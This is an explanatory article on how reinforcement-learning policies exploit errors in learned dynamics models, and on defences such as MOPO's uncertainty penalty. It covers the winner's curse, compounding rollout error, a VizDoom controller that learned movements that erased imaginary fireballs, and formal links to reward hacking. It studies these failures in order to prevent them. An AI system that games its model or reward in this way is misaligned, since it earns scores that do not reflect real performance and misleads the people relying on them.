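# Uncertainty penalties and pessimism against policies that exploit learned dynamics models

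## Training a policy inside a model learned from data

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by pursuing a numerical reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program does much of its practice in a learned simulation, a neural network trained on records of how the real system behaved. This reduces the practice needed on the real system, but the network is never entirely accurate, and a program that optimises hard against it may learn behaviour that works only in the simulation. Uncertainty penalties and pessimism guard against this.

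### States, actions, rewards and value

A one-legged robot hops forward in a physics simulator, and a log records its past runs. The robot's state at each instant is a list of numbers giving the positions and velocities of its body and joints. Its action is the set of torques its motors apply next. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which for a hopping robot is mostly its forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The log is a long list of transitions, each made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′.

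A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from the current state. Its return over a run is the sum of the rewards. Most methods discount that sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps whose rewards contribute substantially to the return, which is 100 in this example.

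The value function V(s) is the expected return when the robot starts in state s and follows the policy. The value function Q(s,a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Two hoppers may be moving at the same speed and earning the same reward at a given moment, but if one is toppling backwards, its value is much lower.

One way to estimate a value is to run the policy many times and average the returns. Most modern algorithms use a recursion instead, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out as

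Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)],

where E is an average over the possible next states s′ and over the actions a′ that the policy would choose there. The algorithm trains a Q-network to match the right-hand side, and it computes that side with the network's own current estimate. This is bootstrapping: estimating a state's long-run value from the current estimate of the next state's value. It makes single transitions usable for learning, with no need for complete runs. It also spreads mistakes, since an inflated estimate at s′ becomes part of the target for s, and then part of the target for whatever state came before s.

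### Learning from a fixed log

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the algorithm uses the results to improve it, and the improved policy acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must instead produce the best policy it can from a fixed dataset, and nobody runs the policy in the true environment until training is over. Levine and colleagues give medicine as a case where this may be the only option. Hospitals have records of past treatments, but no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients in order to learn.

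A policy can only outperform the behaviour in the log by departing from it, and the log does not contain the outcome of the departure. Levine and colleagues use the term "counterfactual queries" for questions about what would have happened under other actions. Suppose the Q-network overrates a steep forward lean. In online training, the hopper tries the lean and falls, and the recorded fall lowers the estimate. In offline training the fall never happens, so the estimate stays too high and bootstrapping spreads the error to the values of earlier states.

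In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) ran soft actor-critic unchanged on a log from a half-trained running robot called HalfCheetah. Soft actor-critic is a standard online algorithm that alternates between training a Q-network and improving the policy against it. It did worse than a random policy, scoring −4.3 on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert. Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the logged actions, scored 36.1.

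A theorem that Levine and colleagues take from earlier work by Ross and others shows that even copying is less reliable without trial and error. Suppose a learner is given the ideal action for every state in the log and copies it, with error rate ε on states like those in the log. Over a run of H steps, the best possible guarantee on its total number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead visit the states its own policy reaches and get the ideal actions there, the guarantee improves to Hε. For a run of 1,000 steps and one error in 10,000, ignoring a constant that both bounds share, that is 100 mistakes against 0.1. One mistake puts the robot in a state unlike any in the log, where the low error rate no longer holds, and it may go on making mistakes until the run ends. These are worst-case figures for copying, and a particular robot may recover easily. This drift away from the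 data, called distributional shift, affects every offline method.

### A network that predicts the next state

A dynamics model predicts the next state from a state and an action. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), "world model" in model-based reinforcement learning usually means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Other parts of AI use the term far more broadly.

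Training the model is ordinary supervised learning on the log, with s and a as inputs and the recorded s′ and r as targets. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) describes this as an advantage over value learning, because the model can learn from every transition even when rewards are rare, and recorded targets give steadier training signals than bootstrapped ones.

The usual design has the network output a probability distribution. For each quantity that it predicts, it gives the mean μ and the variance σ² of a Gaussian, or bell curve. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, fitted such networks by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded next states as probable as possible. For a single quantity this comes down to minimising, over all recorded transitions, the sum of

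(s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ².

The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so predicting a larger variance reduces the penalty for an error. The second term increases with the predicted variance. Their sum is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns to output a wide bell curve where the recorded outcomes scatter widely around its mean and a narrow one where they stay close to it. The network also predicts a mean and variance for the reward.

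An ensemble is several such networks trained separately on the same log. Chua and colleagues used five, and Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used seven. To make the networks differ, both groups trained each one on its own resampled copy of the log, drawing transitions at random with replacement until the copy was as long as the original. Each copy repeats some transitions and omits a little over a third of them. Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping of values. Where the log is dense, the data constrain all the networks to nearly the same prediction, but where it is thin, their predictions can differ and generally do.

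Gaussian outputs and ensembles are meant for two different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, which the variance output is meant to capture. When a robot hops on loose gravel, for example, its foot sometimes grips and sometimes slides, even from the same state and with the same torques. A million more recorded landings would give precise odds but wouldn't make the next landing predictable. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance due to too little data, and the spread among the ensemble's predictions is a sign of it. If the robot stays close to upright in every logged run, the model has no examples of what happens when it leans back by thirty degrees. The physics there may be regular, and a few recorded cases would be enough to learn it.

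Chua and colleagues warn that the model's predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. A low variance on such inputs is therefore no evidence that the prediction is accurate.

### Model-based policy optimization

Many methods that defend against model errors build on model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an algorithm Janner and colleagues published in 2019. The original, online form of MBPO repeats the following steps.

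1. Run the current policy in the true environment and add the transitions to a store, the environment buffer.
2. Train the ensemble on that buffer. The authors did this once every 1,000 environment steps.
3. Pick a recorded state at random from the buffer.
4. Roll the policy forward from there for k steps inside the model. At each step the policy chooses an action, the algorithm picks one member of the ensemble at random, and it draws the next state and reward from that member's Gaussian.
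5. Add the imagined transitions to a second store, the model buffer.
6. Update the Q-network and the policy with soft actor-critic on transitions drawn from the buffers.

The last step in the published listing of MBPO includes only the model buffer, but Yu and colleagues, who built on MBPO, describe the update as using both real and imagined transitions.

MBPO's central design choice is to start imagined rollouts from recorded states. Several earlier methods started every rollout where a real run begins, so the model had to predict hundreds of steps in a row, each from its own previous output, and small errors compounded. MBPO replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones, 400 for every step in the true environment. Because the log contains hoppers in mid-air, landing and about to fall, short rollouts from all of these states still cover the whole of a run. The Q-network accounts for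 rewards beyond the k-th step through bootstrapping.

The rollouts are short. On Hopper, a benchmark with a one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training, and keeping it at 1 throughout preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed only 300,000 environment steps to match the performance that soft actor-critic reached after 3 million.

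MBPO becomes an offline method if it stops collecting new experience and uses the fixed log as its environment buffer. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that this buffer both provides the training data, which determines where the model is accurate, and supplies the states from which rollouts start. Online, the training data and the starting states keep improving. If the policy finds a manoeuvre that the model overrates, the failure shows up in the next round of real experience, and retraining corrects the model. Offline, the model is never corrected, and the policy can settle on the manoeuvre permanently. This failure is known as model exploitation.

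### The D4RL benchmark

Researchers comparing offline methods need shared logs and a way to score the resulting policies. The D4RL datasets, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020, became a common standard and remain in use. *Minari* (2026) describes a public collection of 338 reinforcement-learning datasets, 31 of them from D4RL, and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports results on D4RL's walking and running robots.

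D4RL also covers mazes, a robot hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving. The most relevant tasks here use three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d, with four main types of log for each.

| Type | Source of the runs | Transitions for Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a soft actor-critic policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
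| mixed, or medium-replay | everything recorded while training up to the medium level | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | half expert runs, half runs of a partly trained or random policy | 2,000,000 |

The true environment for these robots is itself a simulator, the physics engine MuJoCo. Fu and colleagues chose simulation because testing a new policy on a real system is hard to standardise, and methods that evaluate a policy from old logs alone were not yet reliable. They concede that their tasks do not explore randomness in the environment in depth, so a model's errors on these benchmarks come mostly from limited data and imperfect fitting.

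The score rescales the return so that 0 is a policy acting uniformly at random and 100 is an expert, which for these robots means a soft actor-critic agent trained online:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

On Hopper, a random policy earns about −20 and the expert earns 3,234. Cloning the medium log gives a policy that earns about 924, for a score of 29. Scores below 0 and above 100 are possible.

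Fu and colleagues also objected that earlier researchers had tuned their algorithms' settings by testing policies in the simulator. Nobody with only a log could do this, so the reported results were too optimistic. Fu and colleagues proposed tuning on some robots and reporting results on others, such as tuning on HalfCheetah and evaluating on Hopper. This matters for any method whose strength depends on a setting chosen by hand.

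Yu and colleagues ran MBPO on these fixed logs with no protection against model errors, averaging over six training runs. It beat cloning on the mixed logs for HalfCheetah (47.3 against 38.4) and Hopper (49.8 against 11.8), but did worse than cloning on Hopper's medium log (4.9 against 29.0) and HalfCheetah's medium-expert log (9.7 against 35.8). The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points on the mixed Hopper log. They suspect that the model generalises badly from the medium logs because a single policy produced each one, so it contains few kinds of action, whereas a mixed log holds data from the whole course of a policy's training.

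Pessimism means assigning lower values than the model predicts to states and actions that the logged data covers poorly. Training on these values favors leaving well-covered states and actions only when the predicted gain outweighs the uncertainty in the prediction.

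## How a policy comes to exploit a model's errors

A policy can exploit a learned model even if the model's errors average out to zero across policies, because training favours the policies that the model happens to overrate.

### The selection effect

Suppose an engineer has 100 candidate policies for the hopping robot, and each would earn a return of 100 in the true environment. The engineer doesn't know this and estimates each return by running the policy inside a learned model. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The estimate for a policy chosen in advance would be right on average, but the engineer picks the policy with the highest estimate, and the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning policy therefore has an estimate of about 125 on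 average, although its true return is 100. With 10 candidates the average winning estimate would be about 115, and with 10,000 it would be nearly 139.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces this bias to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The best of several unbiased estimates therefore tends to be an overestimate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that this effect is known in economics and management as the winner's curse, post-decision surprise or the optimizer's curse.

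Choosing a policy by its estimated return can still be worthwhile. If the candidates' true returns also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 around 100, the chosen policy's estimated return averages about 135 and its true return about 118. It is better on average than a random pick, but by only about half as much as the model predicted.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated return does harm when the estimates have larger errors for some policies than for others, as they do in a model trained on a fixed log. Suppose 50 candidate policies stay close to the logged behaviour, with true returns of 100 and estimation errors of standard deviation 2. Another 50 depart from it, with true returns of 80 and errors of standard deviation 20. The highest estimate will be about 104 in the first group and about 125 in the second. This rule will therefore almost always select a policy from the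 second group, giving a return of 80 instead of 100.

Training by gradient ascent searches far more than 100 candidates. Neighbouring policies share most of their errors, so these figures don't apply exactly, but each update still moves towards whatever the model overrates. For this reason, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls this risk more severe than ordinary prediction error.

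Better accuracy on held-out data does not remove the problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied a one-step decision, assigning refugees to cities to raise their chances of employment. They built synthetic data that closely matched the real problem, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. Following a published procedure, they fit a model of employment, chose the assignment with the highest predicted employment, and used the same model to estimate the gain. The estimated gain was about 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may still be real, and one of the teams behind them has since responded to the criticism with estimates that don't depend on a model.

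Researchers often try to prevent this bias by splitting the data, fitting one model to choose the policy and another to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that this removes only the errors due to chance in one sample. Models fitted to separate samples can still share a bias. For example, regularization, which is usually used to prevent overfitting, pulls both models' estimates towards zero wherever data are thin. This bias is small on the historical data, so both models pass accuracy tests, but it can become large on the cases that a new policy produces.

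### Errors that grow along a rollout

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a bound on how fast errors can compound when a model predicts from its own output. Suppose that a single prediction from a correct starting state lands within a distance Δ of the truth. Suppose also that one step of the dynamics can stretch the gap between two nearby states by at most a factor K, called the Lipschitz constant. After two steps, the error consists of the first step's error, stretched by up to K, plus a new error of up to Δ. After n steps it is at most

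Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

For K the bound uses the smaller of two constants, the model's and the true environment's. If each step adds at most 1 cm of error to the robot's position, the bound gives these figures:

| Stretching factor K | Error after 15 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 cm | 10 cm |
| 1.0 | 15 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 32 cm | more than 1 km |

The last figure means only that the bound is no longer useful to the engineer. Asadi and colleagues prove that the bound is tight for deterministic linear systems, so in the worst case errors do grow this way.

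Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction errors grow over long rollouts. They trained networks on simulated linear systems whose stability they could set directly. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. Predictions degraded quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones the error diverged too fast to plot. They concluded that the system's dynamics influence long-range error more than the network's design does. Balancing tasks such as hopping are difficult to predict because a small tilt grows into a fall. Contact with the ground makes prediction harder still, because a foot that lands slightly early or late sends the body on a different course. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists contact-heavy tasks among those where long rollouts are intrinsically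 brittle, and concludes that none of the available remedies eliminates the problem.

The bound uses the same Δ for all states, but a learned model's error is larger away from its training data, and a rollout moves away from that data as errors accumulate. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues show an example in which the gap between predicted and true reward widens from about 0.1 to 1.3 over seven displayed frames.

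Compounding of model errors may, on its own, lower a good policy's predicted return as easily as it raises a bad one's. Selection then keeps the policies whose predicted return was raised by these errors.

### A policy that put out imaginary fireballs

The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), not to be confused with the 2026 work of the same title. It uses a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and a policy solves the task if it averages more than 750 over 100 runs.

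Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a random policy. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this learned model of the game, using an evolutionary algorithm to search for parameters that gave longer survival.

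In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller also received the recurrent network's hidden state, which gave it something like access to the game engine's memory. It could learn which movements pushed that memory into a state where no fireball appeared.

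Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was a setting called temperature (τ), which controls the randomness of each sampled prediction. The recurrent network represents the next moment as a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct possibilities such as "the monster fires" and "the monster waits". At low temperature the samples nearly always follow the most likely possibility, and raising the temperature makes unlikely ones more common and the fireballs less predictable. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game.

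| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

The imagined score falls with each increase in temperature, whereas the real score peaks at 1.15. Anyone who picked a controller by its imagined score would have chosen the one trained at 0.10, which did no better in the real game than random movement.

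Part of the gap at low temperature arises because the learned game is too easy. At τ = 0.1 the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so the controller learns nothing about dodging. The fireball trick is exploitation in the stricter sense, because the controller had to find the movements that trigger it.

Raising the temperature also adds randomness everywhere, even where the model is accurate, and too much randomness makes the learned game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing in the real game, which is impossible with only logged data.

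A learned model's own scores may be a poor guide to how well a policy performs in the real environment. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game where two teams of five heroes fight over towers. Imagined episodes lasted 1,400 steps. Kieto used real games to measure the policy and retrain the model, but never to update the policy directly. In two runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games on one side of the map, then dropped to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates.

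During the slower run's collapse, imagined reward, imagined deaths and the other measures Kieto took inside the model correlated only weakly with real wins (at most 0.37 in absolute value). Real kills and deaths had correlations with wins above 0.8, and both were falling. The policy was learning to avoid fights, since the reward penalised deaths and the model gave heroes too much reward for gathering experience in safety.

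On its original training games, the model predicted the right rate of tower falls. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times the real rate. Retraining on the policy's own recent games brought this down to 1.16. Kieto then froze each version of the model and trained policies in it from the same start. Policies trained in the retrained model won 58.2% of real games, compared with 49.0% for those trained in the original. Kieto tested only one game against one opponent and did not repeat the main training runs. Retraining also needs fresh experience, which offline learning rules out.

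### A definition based on rankings

The terms for this failure developed gradually. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, traces "model bias" and "compounding error" in reinforcement learning to at least the early 2010s, with roots in control theory. By 2018 researchers were describing policies that "exploit" regions where a model has little data, and the term "model exploitation" followed the work of Ha and Schmidhuber and of Janner and colleagues. Roboticists use "reality gap" for cases where a controller tuned in a hand-built physics simulator fails on a real machine. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), from Google Research, uses "reality gap" and "simulator exploitation" interchangeably.

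*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* then offers a formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π in the true environment and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the learned model, with the same reward function in both. The model is exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

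Suppose that an upright gait truly earns 95 and a steep forward lean earns 30. A model that predicts 100 for the gait and 120 for the lean ranks them in the wrong order, which the paper calls a value inversion. A model that predicts 145 and 80 is wrong by 50 on each, but it ranks them correctly, so a policy chosen with it would still be the right one. The robotics survey recommends checking whether a learned environment preserves the ranking of policies, in addition to the usual tests of image quality and likelihood.

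### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities in every state. On such a set, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable. A model is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same return under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank every pair of policies in the same order.

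A policy's return changes smoothly with its action probabilities, so at each policy there is a gradient, the direction of change that raises the return fastest. The learned model's gradient differs from the true environment's. Suppose a policy has two adjustable quantities, and the true gradient is (1, 0) while the model's is (1, 1), 45 degrees away. If the first quantity falls by one small unit and the second rises by two, the true return changes by −1 and the predicted return by −1 + 2 = +1. The policies before and after this change form an inverted pair, meaning that the model ranks the worse one higher.

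Such a direction exists unless the two gradients point the same way. To rule it out everywhere, the gradients would have to agree at every policy in the open subset where neither is zero. The proof uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. For functions of this type, the gradients' agreement on a small region extends to the whole space of policies. The two models would then rank all policies identically, a case the theorem excludes.

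The result still holds when we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best achievable return, or only nearly deterministic policies.

However, the theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It proves that an inverted pair exists, but not that training will find one or that the loss will be large. In the example above, following the model's gradient (1, 1) would also raise the true return, because the angle between the two gradients is under 90 degrees. The model's gradient points toward lower true return only when the angle is wider than that.

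The theorem also does not automatically cover neural-network policies. A network with far fewer weights than the environment has states cannot vary its behaviour in each state independently, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open subset. The same paper compares a three-state environment with a copy whose transition probabilities are mixed with 30% pure chance. On a narrow set of policies controlled by a single number, both versions rank all the policies in the same order.

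### The relation to reward hacking

Reward hacking is the parallel failure in which the reward function, rather than the dynamics model, is wrong. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues gave it a similar definition, under which two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Every exploitable pair of models yields a hackable pair of rewards. Suppose the models rank two policies, π and π′, in opposite order, and π is better in the true environment. We can construct a new reward that favors π′. For each state and action, this reward is how often π′ takes that action in that state in the true environment, with later visits discounted, minus the same count for π. Under the new reward, π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is positive. Under the original reward π is better, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite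 order.

Not every hackable pair of reward functions corresponds to an exploitable model error. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and another gives 1 for pressing the right button, whatever the state. Always pressing left is best under the first and worst under the second, so the pair is hackable. But the return depends only on which button the policy presses, so every model of the environment, however inaccurate its predictions of the next state, ranks always pressing left and always pressing right correctly.

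The two failures also differ on finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, a finite set always admits a second reward function that differs from the original in an interesting way without being hackable. No such guarantee exists for models. The counterexample is a harmless set of three policies that every possible model ranks the same way, so no model can differ in an interesting way. It is not yet known which finite sets admit safe but imperfect models.

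### How far ahead an imperfect model can safely plan

Ranking two policies in the wrong order hardly matters if their returns are 95.0 and 95.1, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version of exploitability with a tolerance, which does allow a guarantee. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher return by more than ε in the true environment and the other has the higher return by more than ε in the model.

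Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and the truth over all states and actions. Total variation is the share of probability that one distribution would have to move to become the other, so δ = 0.01 means that the model never misplaces more than 1% of the probability. The proof starts from the simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far a model's error can distort a policy's value. The original version is so loose that it becomes vacuous at the large discount factors in common use, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced it with the tightest possible one. In this setting it limits the distortion to

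B = h − h / (1 + (h−1)δ).

If a pair is ε-exploitable, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B must exceed ε. Keeping B at or below ε therefore rules out such pairs, and solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H(ε,δ) = [ (1+ε) + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

Any model with worst-case error δ has no inversions larger than ε if the effective horizon is at most H. For ε = 1, the most a policy can earn in a single step, H is 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 therefore allows an effective horizon of 11. A horizon of 100, which corresponds to the common discount factor γ = 0.99, requires an error of about 0.0001.

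A hopping robot can illustrate the example used to prove that the formula is tight. The robot earns 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall, because it can never get up. One of its two actions is safe, and the other causes a fall with probability 0.01 per step. The learned model swaps the two actions, so a policy optimized in the model chooses the risky one. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the model's mistake lowers the return by exactly 1. At an effective horizon of 100, the safe action is worth 100 and the risky one about 50, so the same 1% error roughly halves the return.

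Part of the severity comes from holding ε fixed as the horizon grows. A loss of 1 is 9% of the maximum return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 100. Accepting a 10% loss at a horizon of 100 allows ε = 10, which raises the permitted error to about 0.001.

The bound is also pessimistic for most models. In the three-state environment, at an effective horizon of 10, a computer search found two exploitable models. Their largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, while the bound allowed 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

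Two assumptions limit the formula's use in robotics. The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, but the robot simulators have continuous ones. It also measures model error by total variation, which, as Asadi and colleagues point out, equals 1 for any two distributions that don't overlap, however close together they are. If the true next position is a single point and the model predicts a different point very close to it, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 shrinks to 2 steps.

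The other difficulty is that δ is the worst error over every state and action, including those that no sensible policy would visit. One badly modelled region is enough to make the guarantee useless, and a fixed log gives no way to measure the error there. Uncertainty penalties rest on a lower bound on return that instead averages an estimated error over the states and actions the policy visits inside the model.

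## Subtracting model uncertainty from the reward

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization; Yu et al., 2020) trains a policy inside a learned model and subtracts a penalty from every imagined reward, in proportion to how wrong the model may be at that state and action. Most offline methods of the time instead kept the policy close to the logged actions. Yu and colleagues wanted a policy that could go beyond the logged data when the predicted gain was worth the risk, because logged behaviour is usually far from the best possible and the new task may differ from the logged one.

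The penalty is derived from a lower bound on a policy's true return. The derivation starts with an exact formula for the error in the predicted return, then puts an upper bound in place of each part that can't be computed from logged data.

### An exact formula for the error

As before, J(π) is the policy's expected return in the true environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return under the learned model. Assume for now that the engineer knows the reward function, so the model can be wrong only about the next state.

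Consider a run that takes its first j steps in the learned model and all later steps in the true environment, and call its expected return W_j. Then W_0 is J(π), and W_j approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows. The total error is therefore a sum of small changes:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (W_1 − W_0) + (W_2 − W_1) + (W_3 − W_2) + …

The runs behind W_j and W_(j+1) differ in a single transition. In both, the policy spends j steps in the model, arrives at some state s and takes an action a. For W_j the true environment supplies the next state, and for W_(j+1) the model does. Both runs then continue in the true environment, where the rest of the run is worth V(s′), the policy's true value. The two returns therefore differ by γ^(j+1) times the average of

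G(s,a) = (average V(s′) under the model) − (average V(s′) in the true environment).

Adding up the changes gives what Yu and colleagues call the telescoping lemma, which they adapted from earlier work:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · Σ γ^t · E[G(s_t, a_t)].

The sum runs over all time steps t, and E is the average over the states and actions the policy visits inside the model.

Suppose the hopping robot lands from a steep lean. The model predicts that the robot always stays up, in a state worth 80, but in the true environment it falls half the time and earns nothing more. The value gap G is 80 − 40 = 40. If every imagined run reaches this landing at step 10, the mistake inflates the predicted return by 0.99^11 × 40, or about 36.

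Because the lemma averages over the model's own rollouts, a program can sample the relevant states and actions without touching the true environment. A badly modelled region that the policy never enters contributes nothing, whereas it would ruin a guarantee based on the worst error anywhere. Moving the error to the other side gives

J(π) = Σ γ^t · E[r(s_t, a_t) − γG(s_t, a_t)].

An engineer who knew G could subtract γG from every imagined reward, and the model would then predict the policy's return exactly. Without knowing even the sign of G, the safe course is to subtract its absolute value:

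J(π) ≥ Σ γ^t · E[r(s_t, a_t) − γ|G(s_t, a_t)|].

A drawback of this approach is that it penalizes a policy as much for model errors that underrate it as for errors that overrate it.

### A distance in place of the value gap

G depends on the policy's true value function V, which the engineer doesn't have. To bound G, Yu and colleagues make a general assumption about V, then measure only how far the model's prediction is from the truth.

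One assumption is that rewards are bounded. If they lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1−γ). In the worst case, all the probability that the model misplaces moves from a next state worth nothing to one worth the maximum, so

|G(s,a)| ≤ r_max/(1−γ) · D(s,a),

where D is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a model that misplaces 1% of the probability can create a value gap of at most 1. The paper's appendix gives two definitions of total variation that differ by a factor of two. With the definition used here, as a share of probability between 0 and 1, the constant is correct for rewards from 0 to r_max and doubles if rewards can fall to −r_max.

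The other assumption is that V is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between two states. Then |G| is at most L times the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When both the model and the environment are deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and actual next states. If the model puts the robot 1 cm from its true position and V changes by at most 5 per centimetre, |G| is at most 5. The total variation distance would be 1, because the two distributions don't overlap, and the bound based on it would be 100.

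Yu and colleagues nevertheless prefer total variation in the general case. Bounded rewards are a mild assumption, whereas an engineer with only logged data can rarely verify that V is smooth. V may well not be smooth for a hopping robot, since a slight difference in lean can determine whether it keeps going or falls.

Both versions are loose because they allow for the worst V consistent with the assumption. *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes MOPO for this looseness, describing uncertainty about the next state as a loose bound on the Bellman error, the error that the model introduces into the target for the Q-network. The tightness of the penalty matters because the guaranteed performance depends on how closely the penalty bounds this error, as *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*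 (2024) proves for a family of pessimistic methods that includes MOPO.

### The penalized reward

Computing D(s,a) would still require the true dynamics. The next step is therefore an assumption: the engineer has a function u(s,a) that is at least as large as the distance at every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a function an admissible error estimator. Let c be the constant from the previous step, either r_max/(1−γ) or L, and set λ = γc. Then λu(s,a) is at least γ|G(s,a)| everywhere. Replace each reward with

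r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

and write J̃(π) for the policy's return in the learned model with these penalized rewards. It follows that

J(π) ≥ J̃(π) for every policy π.

A policy that earns 80 in the penalized model earns at least 80 on average in the true environment. This holds even for the policy selected because its estimate is the highest. If the model must also learn the reward, the same argument works with the reward as an extra coordinate of the next state, provided that u covers errors in both.

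The result depends on the error estimator being admissible, meaning that its estimate is never smaller than the model's true error. This must hold even at states and actions missing from the log, where the engineer has no data to check the estimate against.

### What the theorem guarantees

MOPO's main result, Theorem 4.4, concerns the policy π̂ that earns the highest return in the penalized model. Let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along a policy's imagined runs, which measures how much model error the policy is exposed to. Then, for every policy π,

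J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε_u(π).

The proof takes four steps:

1. J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂), because the penalized return is a lower bound.
2. J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π), because π̂ is the best policy in the penalized model.
3. J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λε_u(π), by the definition of the penalty.
4. Ĵ(π) ≥ J(π) − λε_u(π), because the model may underrate π by up to this amount.

The factor of two comes from the last two steps. The penalty can lower a good policy's score, and the model can also underestimate the policy's return.

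If π is the policy that recorded the log, the model was learned from π's own transitions, so u should be small along its runs, and the learned policy should be about as good or better. If π is the optimal policy, the theorem limits the learned policy's shortfall to 2λ times the optimal policy's exposure to model error. The log can contain a lot of bad behaviour as long as it also covers the states and actions that the optimal policy needs. If it doesn't, the limit may be too large to be useful. Between these extremes, the theorem guarantees a return close to that of the best policy whose exposure is small. Allowing more exposure brings in better policies but weakens the guarantee for each of them. The inequality holds at every level of exposure, so there is no need to choose one.

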